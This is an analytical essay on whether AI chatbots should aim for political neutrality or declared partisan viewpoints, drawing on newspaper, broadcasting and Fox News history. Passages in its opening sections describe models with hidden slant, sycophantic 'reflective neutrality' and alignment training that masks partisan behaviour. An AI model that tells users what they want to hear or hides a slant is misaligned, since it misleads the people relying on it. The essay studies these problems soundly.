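# One neutral AI assistant or many openly partisan ones

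## The two targets and the terms used to compare them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many people's political questions. *AI's Political Architecture*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, reports a survey estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Developers therefore need an alignment target for such questions, meaning the behavior they try to give a model, as distinct from the method they use to train it. They can aim for a neutral assistant, which favors no side on contested political questions, whoever asks. Alternatively, society can rely on many declared-viewpoint models, whose makers tell users which political or moral outlook each one expresses. Hall thinks the market could still move toward either approach.

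If a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, a neutral assistant would give the case for abolition (courts convict innocent people, nobody can reverse an execution, and defendants' race and wealth affect who is executed) and the case for keeping the penalty (some murderers deserve to die, and the threat of execution may deter others). It would note that researchers dispute the evidence on deterrence, and it would not give a verdict. A model with an announced progressive outlook would recommend abolition and argue for it, while one with an announced law-and-order outlook would do the same for keeping the penalty.

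A fourth model might have a hidden slant. Slant is a systematic tendency to favor one side, intended or not, and it is hidden when users aren't told about it. Its answer could look much like the neutral one. It might develop three arguments for abolition, with the names of exonerated prisoners, and then add one sentence on what "some people feel" about justice for victims. Every statement in it could be true. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) lists the usual ways of slanting an answer: leaving out key facts, picking convenient examples, framing, and casting doubt on the other side's sources.

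Real models already differ on this question. Hall and his coauthors showed survey respondents several models' answers to it. The respondents rated the answer from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as clearly left-slanted, the one from Google's Gemini as neutral, and the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. These were default responses, the ones a model gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular perspective.

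Balanced wording may also be superficial. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares one model before and after alignment training. Given the opening words of a sentence about abortion access, the earlier version continued in a partisan voice, while the aligned version summarized both sides. The paper argues that such training is shallow and leaves the model's partisan structure intact. If so, a neutral answer to a direct question is weak evidence of how the model behaves on tasks where the politics are less obvious.

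An assistant can be neutral and still affect how people vote. Developers could train a model so that talking to it never changed anyone's vote, but Stray points out that the model would then have to withhold or argue against any good reason for people to change their minds.

### Pluralism inside one source or across many

Hallin and Mancini (2004), in *Comparing Media Systems*, distinguish external from internal pluralism. External pluralism is found across a media system as a whole, in a range of outlets that each reflect the views of some group. In early twentieth-century Denmark, for example, each town had four newspapers, one for each major party. Internal pluralism is found within each outlet, usually through balanced content and a lack of ties to parties. A neutral assistant is an attempt at internal pluralism, and a market of models with declared viewpoints is an attempt at external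 pluralism.

Internal pluralism can also mean giving several political forces a place inside one organization. In the 1980s, for example, the Italian public broadcaster RAI ran one channel under the Christian Democrats, another under the secular parties and a third under the Communists. The nearest equivalent in AI is steerable pluralism, one model's ability to speak faithfully from whatever perspective a user asks for. This offers a third option besides the two targets, in which a single company could supply many viewpoints.

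Hallin and Mancini also describe a drawback on each side. Where outlets have open leanings, supporters of different parties tend to buy different papers, a pattern called political sorting in this comparison. Where outlets claim to be balanced, readers may disagree about which way they slant. German readers of the time could easily place their national papers from left to right, whereas Americans on the left thought all the media slanted right and Americans on the right thought it all slanted left.

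### Neutrality of an answer, a system and an ecosystem

"Neutral" can describe one reply, one product or the whole market, and any one of these can be neutral when the others are not. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) sort eight techniques by these levels and call them approximations because they think none achieves full neutrality.

Four techniques apply to a single answer. The model can refuse, avoid the question by giving related facts (such as how many states have the death penalty), present all the reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and attach a description of its bias. Presenting all the reasonable viewpoints in one answer is close to what other researchers call Overton pluralism.

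At the level of a system, let M(x) be the output of model M for the question x. Uniform neutrality holds when

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

for any two distinct sets of background information K and L. If K describes a user in Texas and L a user in Vermont, both should get about the same answer on the death penalty. K and L can also describe topics, so that a question about Donald Trump and the same question about Barack Obama meet with a similar tone. The condition is about consistency only. A model that urged abolition on every user alike would satisfy it.

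Reflective neutrality is nearly the opposite. For every user U_j with bias j, the system answers with a model M_j that has the same bias. The Texan who favors executions hears the case for them, and the Vermonter who opposes them hears the case against. Fisher and colleagues take the name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. In practice this is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what it infers they want to hear, unless the user has knowingly chosen the match. And no system can have both properties once its users disagree: if the answers track the users' politics, they are not uniform. A developer who promises "neutrality" without saying which kind has promised very little. (The remaining technique at this level, system transparency, is a published description of the model's biases, for which Fisher and colleagues suggest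 something like a nutrition label.)

The ecosystem level is where declared-viewpoint models come in. Neutrality through diversity is the proposal that a set of differently slanted models can be balanced as a whole. Fisher and colleagues count an ecosystem of n models as approximately neutral if

Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k

where Var is some measure of diversity and k a threshold that somebody has to choose.

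If Var is the ordinary variance, the condition has a serious weakness, because variance measures how spread out the models are but not where they are centered. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), three models at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1 have a mean of −0.5. They deviate from it by −0.4, 0 and +0.4, so their variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3, or about 0.107. Three models at −0.4, 0 and +0.4 have a mean of 0 but the same deviations, and therefore the same variance. If k is 0.1, both ecosystems meet the condition, even though every model in the first leans left and its users would never get an answer from the right.

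A market can be quite varied and still lean to one side, and the real market is close to this. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Grok was the exception.

One could also require the mean to lie near zero, but then someone has to decide whether popular models should count for more. If 80% of users in the centered ecosystem choose the model at −0.4 and the other two models get 10% each, the average user meets a slant of −0.28. Someone also has to decide which scale to use and where zero is on it. Stray and colleagues analyzed the positions of 7,434 Americans on twenty issues and found that opinions on the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative axis. Models spread from left to right on that axis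 could therefore all take the same position on the death penalty.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that no system can be fully neutral, in part because there is no neutral point. Moderate views between left and right are political positions too. A compromise on the death penalty, such as keeping it only for terrorism, is a policy with its own supporters and opponents.

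*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) illustrates the point with a state that supplies some good. If one citizen wants −4 units and another wants 6, a supply of 1 is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no quantity is equally far from all three. The state could supply 1,000 units, which would make the three distances nearly equal in proportion, but nobody wants that much. A chatbot that refuses every political question is much like that supply of 1,000 units, because it is equally far from what everyone wants and useless to them.

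A model does not avoid the problem by staying silent. Iwasa repeats an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz took from Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel, and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins, and the weaker one may not consider him neutral. Likewise, a model that declines to discuss the death penalty leaves existing law in place, which suits supporters of the penalty in Texas and opponents of it in Vermont. Raz concluded more generally that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline used to judge it, and that there are always several baselines and no rational ground for preferring one.

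Neutrality is also hard to achieve in practice. Developers train models on human writing and human ratings, both of which carry biases. Because models generate text partly by chance, even a model that was neutral on average would produce some slanted replies.

Fisher and colleagues' reply also comes from Raz, who wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Even if perfect neutrality is unattainable, one model can be closer to it than another. Raz's support is awkward, because on Iwasa's reading his book argues that neutrality can be neither achieved nor even approximated. But Raz was arguing against a state that tries to have an equal effect on everyone's chances of living by their own idea of a good life, which is a much larger task than giving a fair account of a dispute, as an assistant tries to do.

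The degrees reply seems right for that smaller purpose. Different baselines will rank some pairs of answers differently, but hardly any defensible baseline would rank the answer with three arguments and a dismissive aside as more neutral than one that argues both cases at full strength. Media research has long worked this way. Hallin and Mancini take it as settled that no journalism is literally neutral, and they compare countries by how far their press leans toward advocacy. Developers can also measure degrees of neutrality. In one test, maximum equal approval, the goal is an answer that opposing sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

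The worry about the stronger side is still partly valid. Stray and colleagues respond that treating the sides equally gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. But they concede that equal treatment may sometimes be the wrong measure. This does not favor declared-viewpoint models by default, because calling a *set* of models balanced also requires a midpoint and a baseline.

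### Mill on hearing the other side from believers

The classic argument for open partisans is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that side, because they cannot say why the opposing reasons fail. He adds that learning those reasons from one's own teachers is not enough, because the teachers will present them in their own way and attach refutations. A person must be able to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them in earnest and as strongly as they can.

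Stray and colleagues cite Mill in support of balanced answers, quoting his demand that we know opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". But in the sentence just before, Mill demands that we hear those views from people who believe them, which counts against a single even-handed summarizer.

Mill's condition does not directly support declared-viewpoint models, though. If a language model holds no political opinions, then a model trained to defend the death penalty believes in it no more than a neutral assistant does, and neither meets the condition as Mill wrote it. People who sincerely hold the view may have built the partisan model, which would bring it closer to meeting the condition, but the user still hears the view secondhand.

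Mill's reason for the condition still applies. He thought that outsiders usually fail to state a case as strongly as its believers do. He also allowed a substitute where an important truth has no opponents, which is to imagine them and supply the best arguments that a skillful devil's advocate could find. A machine could play that role under either target. Whether a neutral assistant would argue each side as well as a dedicated advocate is an empirical question that *On Liberty* cannot settle.

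Mill attached a further condition that advocates of many models tend to leave out. He thought open debate would not cure sectarianism and often made committed partisans worse. In his view, it benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who listens to both sides, while errors harden into prejudice among people who listen to only one. So his argument supports having a variety of partisan models if users consult several of them, but counts against it if each user settles on one that suits their views.

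### Five standards of comparison

Fisher and colleagues rate their techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. They judge that uniform neutrality does well on everything except user agency, while neutrality through diversity does well on utility, fairness and user agency but poorly on safety and clarity. Those criteria suit a developer picking a technique, but choosing between two arrangements for a whole society also requires standards for what happens between groups of users.

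Accuracy covers whether the models' factual statements are true and whether users come away with truer beliefs. Both targets put it at risk, because a partisan model may slant the facts and a neutral one may treat a settled question as open. For example, when Gemini was asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, it left the answer to each individual. Fisher and colleagues add that including political camps equally can introduce misinformation if the quality of information differs between them.

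Trust across groups means that people on opposing sides are willing to rely on the same source. Neutrality is the obvious way to earn this trust, but there may be others. Stray and colleagues note that mediators with open ties to one party sometimes succeed, and they allow that an AI openly aligned with a particular view could be broadly trusted.

User autonomy is whether people can choose their sources knowingly and reach their own conclusions. Concentration of influence is how far a few developers can push public opinion in one direction. The two can conflict. Suppose 100 million people use one assistant with a slight hidden slant, and it changes one vote in a hundred. That is a million votes, all moved in the same direction. Now suppose those people are split evenly between two openly partisan models with opposing views, and each changes three votes in a hundred. Three million votes change,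 but the net shift is zero. The single assistant does worse on concentration. Which does worse on autonomy depends on how much disclosure matters, since the partisan models change three times as many votes but their users knew what they were choosing.

The last standard is a shared basis of fact, meaning whether people who disagree about policy at least start from the same information. It is separate from trust, since two camps could each fully trust their own model and still hold different beliefs about how many death-row prisoners courts have exonerated. Stray and colleagues consider this standard very important, and prefer one AI source that everyone trusts to several conflicting sources that hostile groups trust separately. They still see good arguments for AI built for advocacy, as long as the public also has several widely used models that all sides trust.

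## American newspapers from party organs to independence

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans read newspapers that openly served a political party, but by 1920 most big-city papers called themselves independent. This long history shows how a country fared with many declared viewpoints, and what happened when most of its sources stopped declaring one. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) uses newspaper directories to trace the change in 152 cities. In 1870, 53% of the political dailies in those cities declared themselves Republican, 36% Democratic and 11% independent.

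### How party papers worked

Party papers earned money from readers and advertisers, but also from the party, often through public funds. Cities had to publish their new laws in local papers, and the councillors who picked the papers usually belonged to a party. *Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2009; journal version 2011) reports that Brooklyn allowed up to $100,000 for this printing, shared among four official party papers. It also cites Ithaca's 1897 charter, under which council members were to name a paper "fairly representing the political party to which they respectively belong".

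Reporters for party papers also got into caucuses and legislative hearings that independent reporters had trouble entering, and party officials told members that subscribing was a duty. In return, the party expected loyalty. When the *Detroit Free Press*, an official Democratic paper, refused to support the Democratic candidate for president in 1872, it risked losing its status as a party organ, and its editor had to raise money to buy out a co-owner who disagreed. Petrova thinks party control was the main difference between party and independent papers. Independent editors could be just as biased, but they chose what to print.

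Some papers were almost a politician's private tool. Thurlow Weed, a political boss in New York, ran the *Albany Evening Journal* and used it in 1838 to support William Seward for governor.

Many readers could buy the other side's paper. Gentzkow and colleagues found that about 65% of the cities with a daily in 1870 had both a Republican and a Democratic one. In another 25%, every daily belonged to the same party. Of the 140 cities in that year's sample, 36 had no daily.

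### What two scandals looked like in print

To see how party loyalty affected the news, Gentzkow and colleagues collected every article that a set of dailies printed during key weeks of two corruption scandals fifty years apart. Both scandals hurt Republican administrations.

On September 4, 1872, during President Grant's campaign for re-election, the *New York Sun* published a letter apparently written by Oakes Ames, a Republican congressman. It listed politicians to whom he had sold shares in Crédit Mobilier, the construction company of the Union Pacific Railroad, on terms that amounted to a bribe. All but one were Republicans, including the vice president. Of the eight pro-Grant Republican papers in the sample, four only alluded to the letter that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The *Albany Evening Journal* called the story a libel "invented by knaves" and "retailed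 by fools".

| Coverage in September 1872 | Pro-Grant Republican papers | Democratic and anti-Grant papers | Independent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts reported | 54% | 69% | 67% |
| Space given (pro-Grant papers = 1) | 1 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| "Lie" and its synonyms, per article | 1.59 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| "We" and its forms, per article | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The word counts cover only the first two paragraphs of each article. The figures for key facts make the Republican papers' coverage look better than it was, because eight of the nine facts were denials by the accused men, which those papers had a strong motive to print. The independent papers could also be sensational. The *Sun*, for example, ran the story under headlines such as "The King of Frauds".

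In April 1922 the *Wall Street News* reported that the government had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome, Wyoming, to an oil company. A court later found the interior secretary, Albert Fall, guilty of taking a bribe. By this time the invective had gone, and the papers used "lie" and the editorial "we" too rarely for the researchers to score them on either. But three Republican papers, including the *Albany Evening Journal*, printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others printed only one of the eight key facts. All but one of the non-Republican papers printed more than half of them.

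The tone of party papers improved much more than their willingness to report bad news about their own side. In some ways the later omission was worse for readers, because a subscriber in Albany in 1872 could tell from the insults that somebody had accused the Republicans of something, while a subscriber in 1922 had no such clue. This is weak evidence about the press as a whole, since it comes from seventeen papers in each scandal. Neither scandal tested whether Democratic papers would bury a story about Democrats, though Gentzkow and colleagues guess that they would have. Still, the evidence suggests that polite, factual prose is a poor guide to whether a source is leaving things out.

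### Why papers became independent

By 1920, 62% of the political dailies in large cities called themselves independent, including those that described themselves as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic", and they had 73% of the circulation. Without the papers that added a party label, the shares were 40% of dailies and 44% of circulation. The choice between openly opposed papers also shrank. Only 21% of cities with a daily still had both a Republican and a Democratic one, and 32% had only independents.

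Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change mainly by cheaper printing and larger markets. Papermakers switched from rags to wood pulp, and the real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. By 1890, faster presses had cut the fixed cost of printing a page to roughly a fifteenth of its 1870 level. National daily circulation grew from 2.6 million copies in 1870 to 33 million in 1920.

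Suppose a story that embarrasses the owner's party would attract C extra buyers, each bringing in a in advertising and costing c in paper and ink. The owner prints it if C(a − c) is more than the party's favor is worth. With 5,000 extra buyers and a margin of one cent, the story earns $50, so a party that offers $80 can keep it out of the paper. If the city doubles, the story attracts 10,000 extra buyers, and if the margin also rises to two cents, it earns $200 and the $80 is no longer enough. This assumes the party's offer stays the same as the paper grows. Petrova points out that a party might pay more for a larger audience, in which case growth would not necessarily free the paper.

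The data partly fit the market explanation. Independent papers had a larger share of circulation in bigger cities, and their share rose faster in cities that grew faster. From this relationship, Gentzkow and colleagues calculate that population growth could account for about a third of the rise in independent circulation. They attribute much of the rest to falling costs and growing advertising revenue, but those changes happened together, so nobody can separate their effects cleanly. Until 1910, more of the growth came from papers founded as independent than from existing papers that dropped their party affiliation.

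Petrova tested the effect of advertising directly, using directory data on 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885. A paper was about 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to be independent where advertisers paid one standard deviation more per reader. Independence might have raised advertising prices, rather than the reverse, so she also looked at Massachusetts, where towns had begun to regulate billboards and handbills. The rules followed a scandal over a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls, so they changed what newspapers could charge for reasons that probably had little to do with party politics. She found the effect there too, at 6 to 10 percentage points outside Boston, though the sample was very small.

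Her results also count against a purely commercial explanation. County seats were richer and had higher advertising rates than other towns, yet they had fewer independent papers, most likely because county governments gave out printing contracts. New papers were more often partisan in the presidential election years of 1880 and 1884. Independent dailies had larger circulations than party dailies, but weeklies made up about 90% of the sample, and independent weeklies had smaller circulations than party weeklies. In those years, 280 papers went from a party to independence and 259 went the other way.

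Some historians give more weight to professional norms. The sociologist Michael Schudson, in *Discovering the News* (1978), connects the ideal of objectivity with the years after the First World War, when propaganda and public relations had made journalists doubt that they could take facts at face value. In 1923 the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code that called for news reports free of opinion and bias. These norms seem to have come too late to have started the change. Newspapers were already using the word "slander" less by the 1880s, and the partisan insults had disappeared from the Teapot Dome coverage a year before the editors wrote their code. Norms may better explain why the practice lasted, especially in towns where competition no longer kept a paper honest.

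### Did party papers change how people voted?

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson used the same directories to study what happened when a paper opened or closed. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), they listed American dailies from 1869 to 2004 and concentrated on the years up to 1928, before radio became a major source of news. They compared the change in turnout in counties that gained or lost a paper with the change in other counties of the same state between the same two elections.

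Turnout probably did not rise just because papers opened where politics was already becoming livelier. They mostly opened where the population was growing, and newcomers tend to vote less, so the bias should hide an effect on turnout instead of creating one. The researchers also looked at commercial, legal and other non-political papers. These opened in growing places too, but turnout did not rise when they opened.

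One more political paper raised turnout in presidential elections by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of this came from a county's first paper, which raised turnout by 1.0 point and the share of eligible voters reading a daily by 25 points. Dividing the turnout gain by the readership gain implies that a new reader became about 4 points more likely to vote. Second and third papers added much less, and having a paper from each party made no detectable difference.

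These results don't support crediting the partisan press with the period's high turnout. Party papers raised turnout no more than unaffiliated ones did, and even in counties without a daily, 69% of eligible voters voted on average. The increase seems to have come from having some local source of political news. Competition between papers may do more elsewhere. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that in Italian cities between 1993 and 2010, papers after the first also raised turnout in municipal elections.

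More surprisingly, the Republican share of the presidential vote barely moved when a Republican paper opened or closed. Gentzkow and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than half a percentage point, and could also rule out that party papers changed the votes of 3% or more of their readers. They offer two explanations. Readers may have discounted claims from a paper whose loyalties they knew, or papers may have chosen the party that their readers already supported. For declared-viewpoint models, the first explanation would mean that disclosure protects people. Under the second, papers had few readers left to convert, so the result is weak evidence about how a partisan source affects someone undecided. The study cannot establish which explanation is right, and research on cable news has found larger effects.

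The study also suggests that many papers kept some of their partisan slant after they stopped declaring it, which left the slant hidden. The researchers searched digitized papers for mentions of the presidential tickets. The Republican ticket received 48% of these mentions in Republican papers and 30% in Democratic papers. Among papers that had since declared themselves independent, the old affiliation still strongly predicted which ticket they mentioned more. Endorsements followed the same pattern. From 1932 to 2004, historically Republican papers endorsed the Republican candidate 90% of the time, and historically Democratic papers did so 45% of the time.

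### What readers chose, and what competition added

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson later studied why some towns had papers from both parties and others did not (*Competition and Ideological Diversity*, 2014). They used data from 1924 and classified each paper by the party it had ever declared for, because there was evidence that papers kept their old slants. Of 1,910 small and medium-sized cities, 960 had no daily, 612 had one and 338 had two or more. A little over half of the cities with two or more dailies had papers from both parties.

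Readers preferred papers that agreed with them. Across 4,294 small towns where both Republican and Democratic papers were on sale, Republican papers sold about 10% more relative to Democratic ones where the Republican share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher. This political sorting pushes every paper in a town toward the majority's party.

Competition, however, pushed new papers to take the opposite side from existing ones. The publisher James Scripps said in 1879 that a second paper just like the first never succeeds, but "a Democratic paper may be established where there is already a Republican". In towns with similar politics, a new paper was 28 percentage points less likely to side with the Republicans if the existing paper was Republican than if it was Democratic.

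Gentzkow and colleagues built a model of the newspaper market, fitted it to the data and simulated it with each of the two forces switched off in turn. With both at work, 143 cities had papers from both parties. When each new paper ignored its competitors, the number fell to 68. Competition therefore roughly doubled the number of such cities. When papers ignored their readers' politics and acted as if every town were evenly split, the number rose to 211. Putting all the papers in a city under one owner cut the number from 143 to 62, mostly because a single owner opened fewer papers.

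But few households made use of the variety. In the simulation 22% of households lived in a city with papers from both parties, and 2.9% actually read both sides. That is about one in eight of those who could have done so. (Circulation records don't show who reads what, so the researchers tuned this part of the model to a handful of readership surveys, mostly from large cities and later years.)

### What carries over to AI models

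This history partly supports the case for declared-viewpoint models. In 1872 the Democratic papers reported what half of the Republican ones left out, so the news was available from the press as a whole. Openly partisan papers also moved few votes, and competition produced more variety than the tastes of local majorities would have. But readers had to choose the right paper to get the facts, and a Republican who read only the *Albany Evening Journal* did not learn what was in the Ames letter. Only a tiny share of people read both sides, and that share matters more for trust across groups and a shared basis of fact than the number of sides on offer.

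This history also gives mixed support to the case for a neutral assistant. Independent papers gave the scandal of 1872 far more space than other papers did, and commercial pressure helped make independence normal without a law. An AI company that wants customers from both parties has a similar reason to avoid slant today. But a paper could call itself independent and keep much of its old slant, and if it was the only paper in its city, there was no competitor to notice the slant.

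Choice is much less local now. A town of 5,000 people often could not support even one daily, but anyone with an internet connection can reach every major chatbot, so a company can serve a political minority scattered across the whole country. Training a leading model from scratch costs far more than a printing press ever did, but giving an existing model a partisan voice takes little more than written instructions or some extra training. A market could therefore have many voices built on a few underlying models. Similarly, nineteenth-century wire services sold the same telegraphed reports to many papers. Sharing models might help to keep a shared basis of fact, but a gap in one model could also appear in every partisan version of it, so a rival version would not guard against that gap.

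A second opinion has also become cheap. In 1880 a year's subscription to a typical reader's paper cost about $72 in the prices of the early 1980s, and a second paper meant paying again. Asking a second chatbot takes a minute and often costs nothing. The 2014 study gives a rough idea of how much easy access might reduce one-sided reading. In one simulation, Gentzkow and colleagues let a planner open papers wherever they were worth their cost and sell them for a few cents a year. About 84% of households then had papers from both parties in their city, and 33% read both. The share reading both was more than ten times the original, but most households still read only one side or no paper, because their preference for agreement had not changed. The 33% figure depends heavily on the model and on the tastes of 1924, so it is at best a hint that easy access helps a great deal but is not enough.

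Slant is also harder to catch in a chatbot than in a newspaper. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that people treat AI more as an adviser than as a broadcaster, and that they cannot see how it put an answer together or what assumptions the answer rests on. A chatbot user can ask what an answer left out, which a reader of the *Albany Evening Journal* could not do in 1922. But the user has to suspect that something is missing, and people who have never heard of an oil lease will not ask about one. Newspapers also printed the same text for everybody, so a rival editor in Albany could buy the *Evening Journal*, see that it had ignored the story and say so in print the next morning. A chatbot answers in private and may word its answers differently for each user, so its rivals would have to question it themselves to find the omissions.

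## Impartial broadcasting and partisan television

Anyone who could afford a press could start a party newspaper, but a radio or television station needs a government license to use the airwaves. Many governments have made balance a condition of that license. The United States did so until 1987. Britain still does, but it lets newspapers take sides, so it has a mix of sources that are required to be impartial and sources that are openly partisan.

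### The Fairness Doctrine and the argument from scarcity

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, adopted the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. Stations had to give a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance, and they had to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable opportunity to reach the audience. The opposing side did not need equal time or a place in the same program. (Equal time for election candidates is a separate rule, which still exists.)

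In 1982, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements that called a nuclear power plant a sound investment. A local peace group complained that the station had neglected the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. But most complaints failed. One unbalanced program did not violate the fairness doctrine, so a complainant had to show that the station's overall coverage of an issue was one-sided. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) discusses how hard that was to prove.

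The legal argument for the doctrine was scarcity. Only so many stations can broadcast without interfering with each other, so the government has to pick a few speakers and exclude the rest. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government could therefore require the stations it licensed to present other people's views. Five years later, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers, even though many towns had only one paper.

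By the mid-1980s the country had several times as many broadcast stations as daily newspapers, and scarcity of frequencies looked like a weak reason to treat them differently. In its 1985 Fairness Report, the FCC concluded that the "multiplicity of voices in the marketplace" already served the public's interest in hearing different views (quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*). In 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the fairness doctrine into law, and the FCC abolished the doctrine two months later.

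### Did stations avoid controversy?

The FCC also complained that the doctrine discouraged the debate it was supposed to promote. Suppose an hour of talk about abortion earns a station $500 and an hour of music earns $400. If the talk carries a 30% risk that the station will have to give opponents a free hour, losing $400 in music revenue, the talk earns an average of $500 − 0.3 × $400 = $380, so the station plays music instead.

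The duty to cover controversial issues should have prevented this, since it made silence a violation too. But the FCC hardly ever enforced that duty. In 1976 it ruled against a West Virginia radio station that had ignored strip mining, a major local issue, and this seems to have been the only such ruling.

Much of the evidence in the 1985 report consisted of broadcasters' own accounts of programs they had dropped or toned down. This is weak evidence, because broadcasters wanted the doctrine abolished. The evidence that politicians used the doctrine against their opponents is better. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes abuses by both parties. In the 1960s, Democrats organized complaints to make small stations drop right-wing programs.

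Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that after the rule ended, news, talk and public affairs formats grew from about 7% of AM stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. This growth is consistent with the charge, and the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such rules, called it "powerful evidence" of a chilling effect. I would call it moderate evidence if only the rule had changed, but AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM, and satellites had made it cheap to sell one talk show to hundreds of stations. The figures also count stations by format, not by which side their programs took. Much of the new talk radio was conservative, so listeners could hear far more about politics than before but still only from one side.

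The repeal probably didn't cause partisan television, though people often blame it for that too. Fox News is a cable channel and doesn't use the scarce frequencies that justified the doctrine.

### Due impartiality in Britain

Under the Communications Act 2003, every licensed British channel must present news with due impartiality. The duty also covers discussion programs on political controversy or current public policy. "Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject, so a program about vaccines doesn't have to give equal time to the claim that vaccines contain microchips.

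Outside the news, the rule lets presenters argue for their own views if the program or series also gives alternative views proper coverage. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, cites the talk station LBC as one that has satisfied the regulator, Ofcom, by being even-handed across its schedule. The rule is stricter for major political matters, where Ofcom requires due impartiality "in each programme or in clearly linked and timely programmes".

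GB News, launched in 2021, has tested how much room there is. Its founding chairman, Andrew Neil, told Rusbridger in *Screen scandal* that the channel started from the belief that existing broadcasters were all "various shades of left". On that view, the impartial system had a hidden slant, and a center-right channel would correct it. Neil left within weeks, and he now thinks the owners have made it the channel of Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party. Farage presents a program there. Rusbridger counts seven sitting MPs who have presented regularly, none from the left or center-left.

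Ofcom has had mixed results enforcing the rules. Ofcom (2023) found a breach after two Conservative MPs interviewed the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, four days before his budget. It later found that five other programs had wrongly used politicians to present news. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two of those decisions, and Ofcom withdrew the other three. The court held that a program cannot be both news and current affairs at once, and that the ban on politicians as newsreaders applies only to news programs. Ofcom (2025) had proposed extending the ban to every type of program, but after broadcasters objected, it dropped the idea and issued new guidance instead.

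Ofcom did better in a case about Rishi Sunak. In February 2024, with an election due within a year, GB News broadcast an hour of audience questions to Sunak, then prime minister. Ofcom said the program gave him a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000. GB News replied that it had planned similar programs with other leaders, and that Labour had put its own on hold when the investigation began. The High Court upheld the fine on December 4, 2026. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the judge found the channel had "no plan B" for achieving balance. GB News is considering an appeal.

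Critics think these cases miss most of the problem, partly because Ofcom relies on viewers to complain. Rusbridger had twenty journalists review GB News programs, and they gave the channel an average compliance score of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. He is a strong critic of GB News, so the score isn't an independent measurement. But he also found that nine of the fifteen programs had drawn no complaints. Relying on complaints is a real weakness, because viewers who chose a channel for its politics have little reason to report its slant.

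Barnett argues that Ofcom invented the distinction between news and current affairs. He seems to be wrong, since the High Court relied on the distinction in 2025. His stronger evidence is a week's analysis of GB News evening programs by two former Ofcom officials, in which 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day. Discussion of such events falls under the impartiality duty however the program is labeled.

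In October 2026 an MP asked Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, about critics who say the regulator is too lenient. Cheshire encouraged two of them "to set up a left-wing version of GB News". This amounts to asking for external pluralism, in which rival channels balance each other, although the law requires each channel to be impartial. The government says it is considering its options.

### Fox News and votes

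American cable news shows how a partisan channel can affect voting where there is no such law. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared towns where cable companies carried Fox News with towns where they didn't. The channel launched in October 1996, and by the November 2000 election it was available in about a fifth of the towns studied. Which towns got it early seems to have been close to random, once the researchers accounted for differences in population and cable systems. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox was available.

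That average hides a larger effect on the people who watched. DellaVigna and Kaplan measured it with a persuasion rate:

f = (y₁ − y₀) / (e₁ − e₀) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y₁ and y₀ are the Republican vote shares with and without Fox, e₁ and e₀ are the shares of people who watch it in each case, and 1 − y₀ is the share left to persuade. If Fox adds half a point to a 50% vote share and 10 points to the audience, then f = 0.005 / 0.10 × 1 / 0.5, or 10%. If it adds only 5 points to the audience, f is 20% for the same gain in votes. The published estimates range from 3% to 28% because nobody knew exactly how many people watched.

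Evidence from later elections suggests that the change in votes was not just a temporary effect on viewers who had yet to learn the channel's slant and discount it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable box. It found that watching Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among viewers who watched because of the channel's position. Channel numbers did not follow local politics, and Fox's cable number did not predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched it. It would have if cable companies had been responding to local taste.

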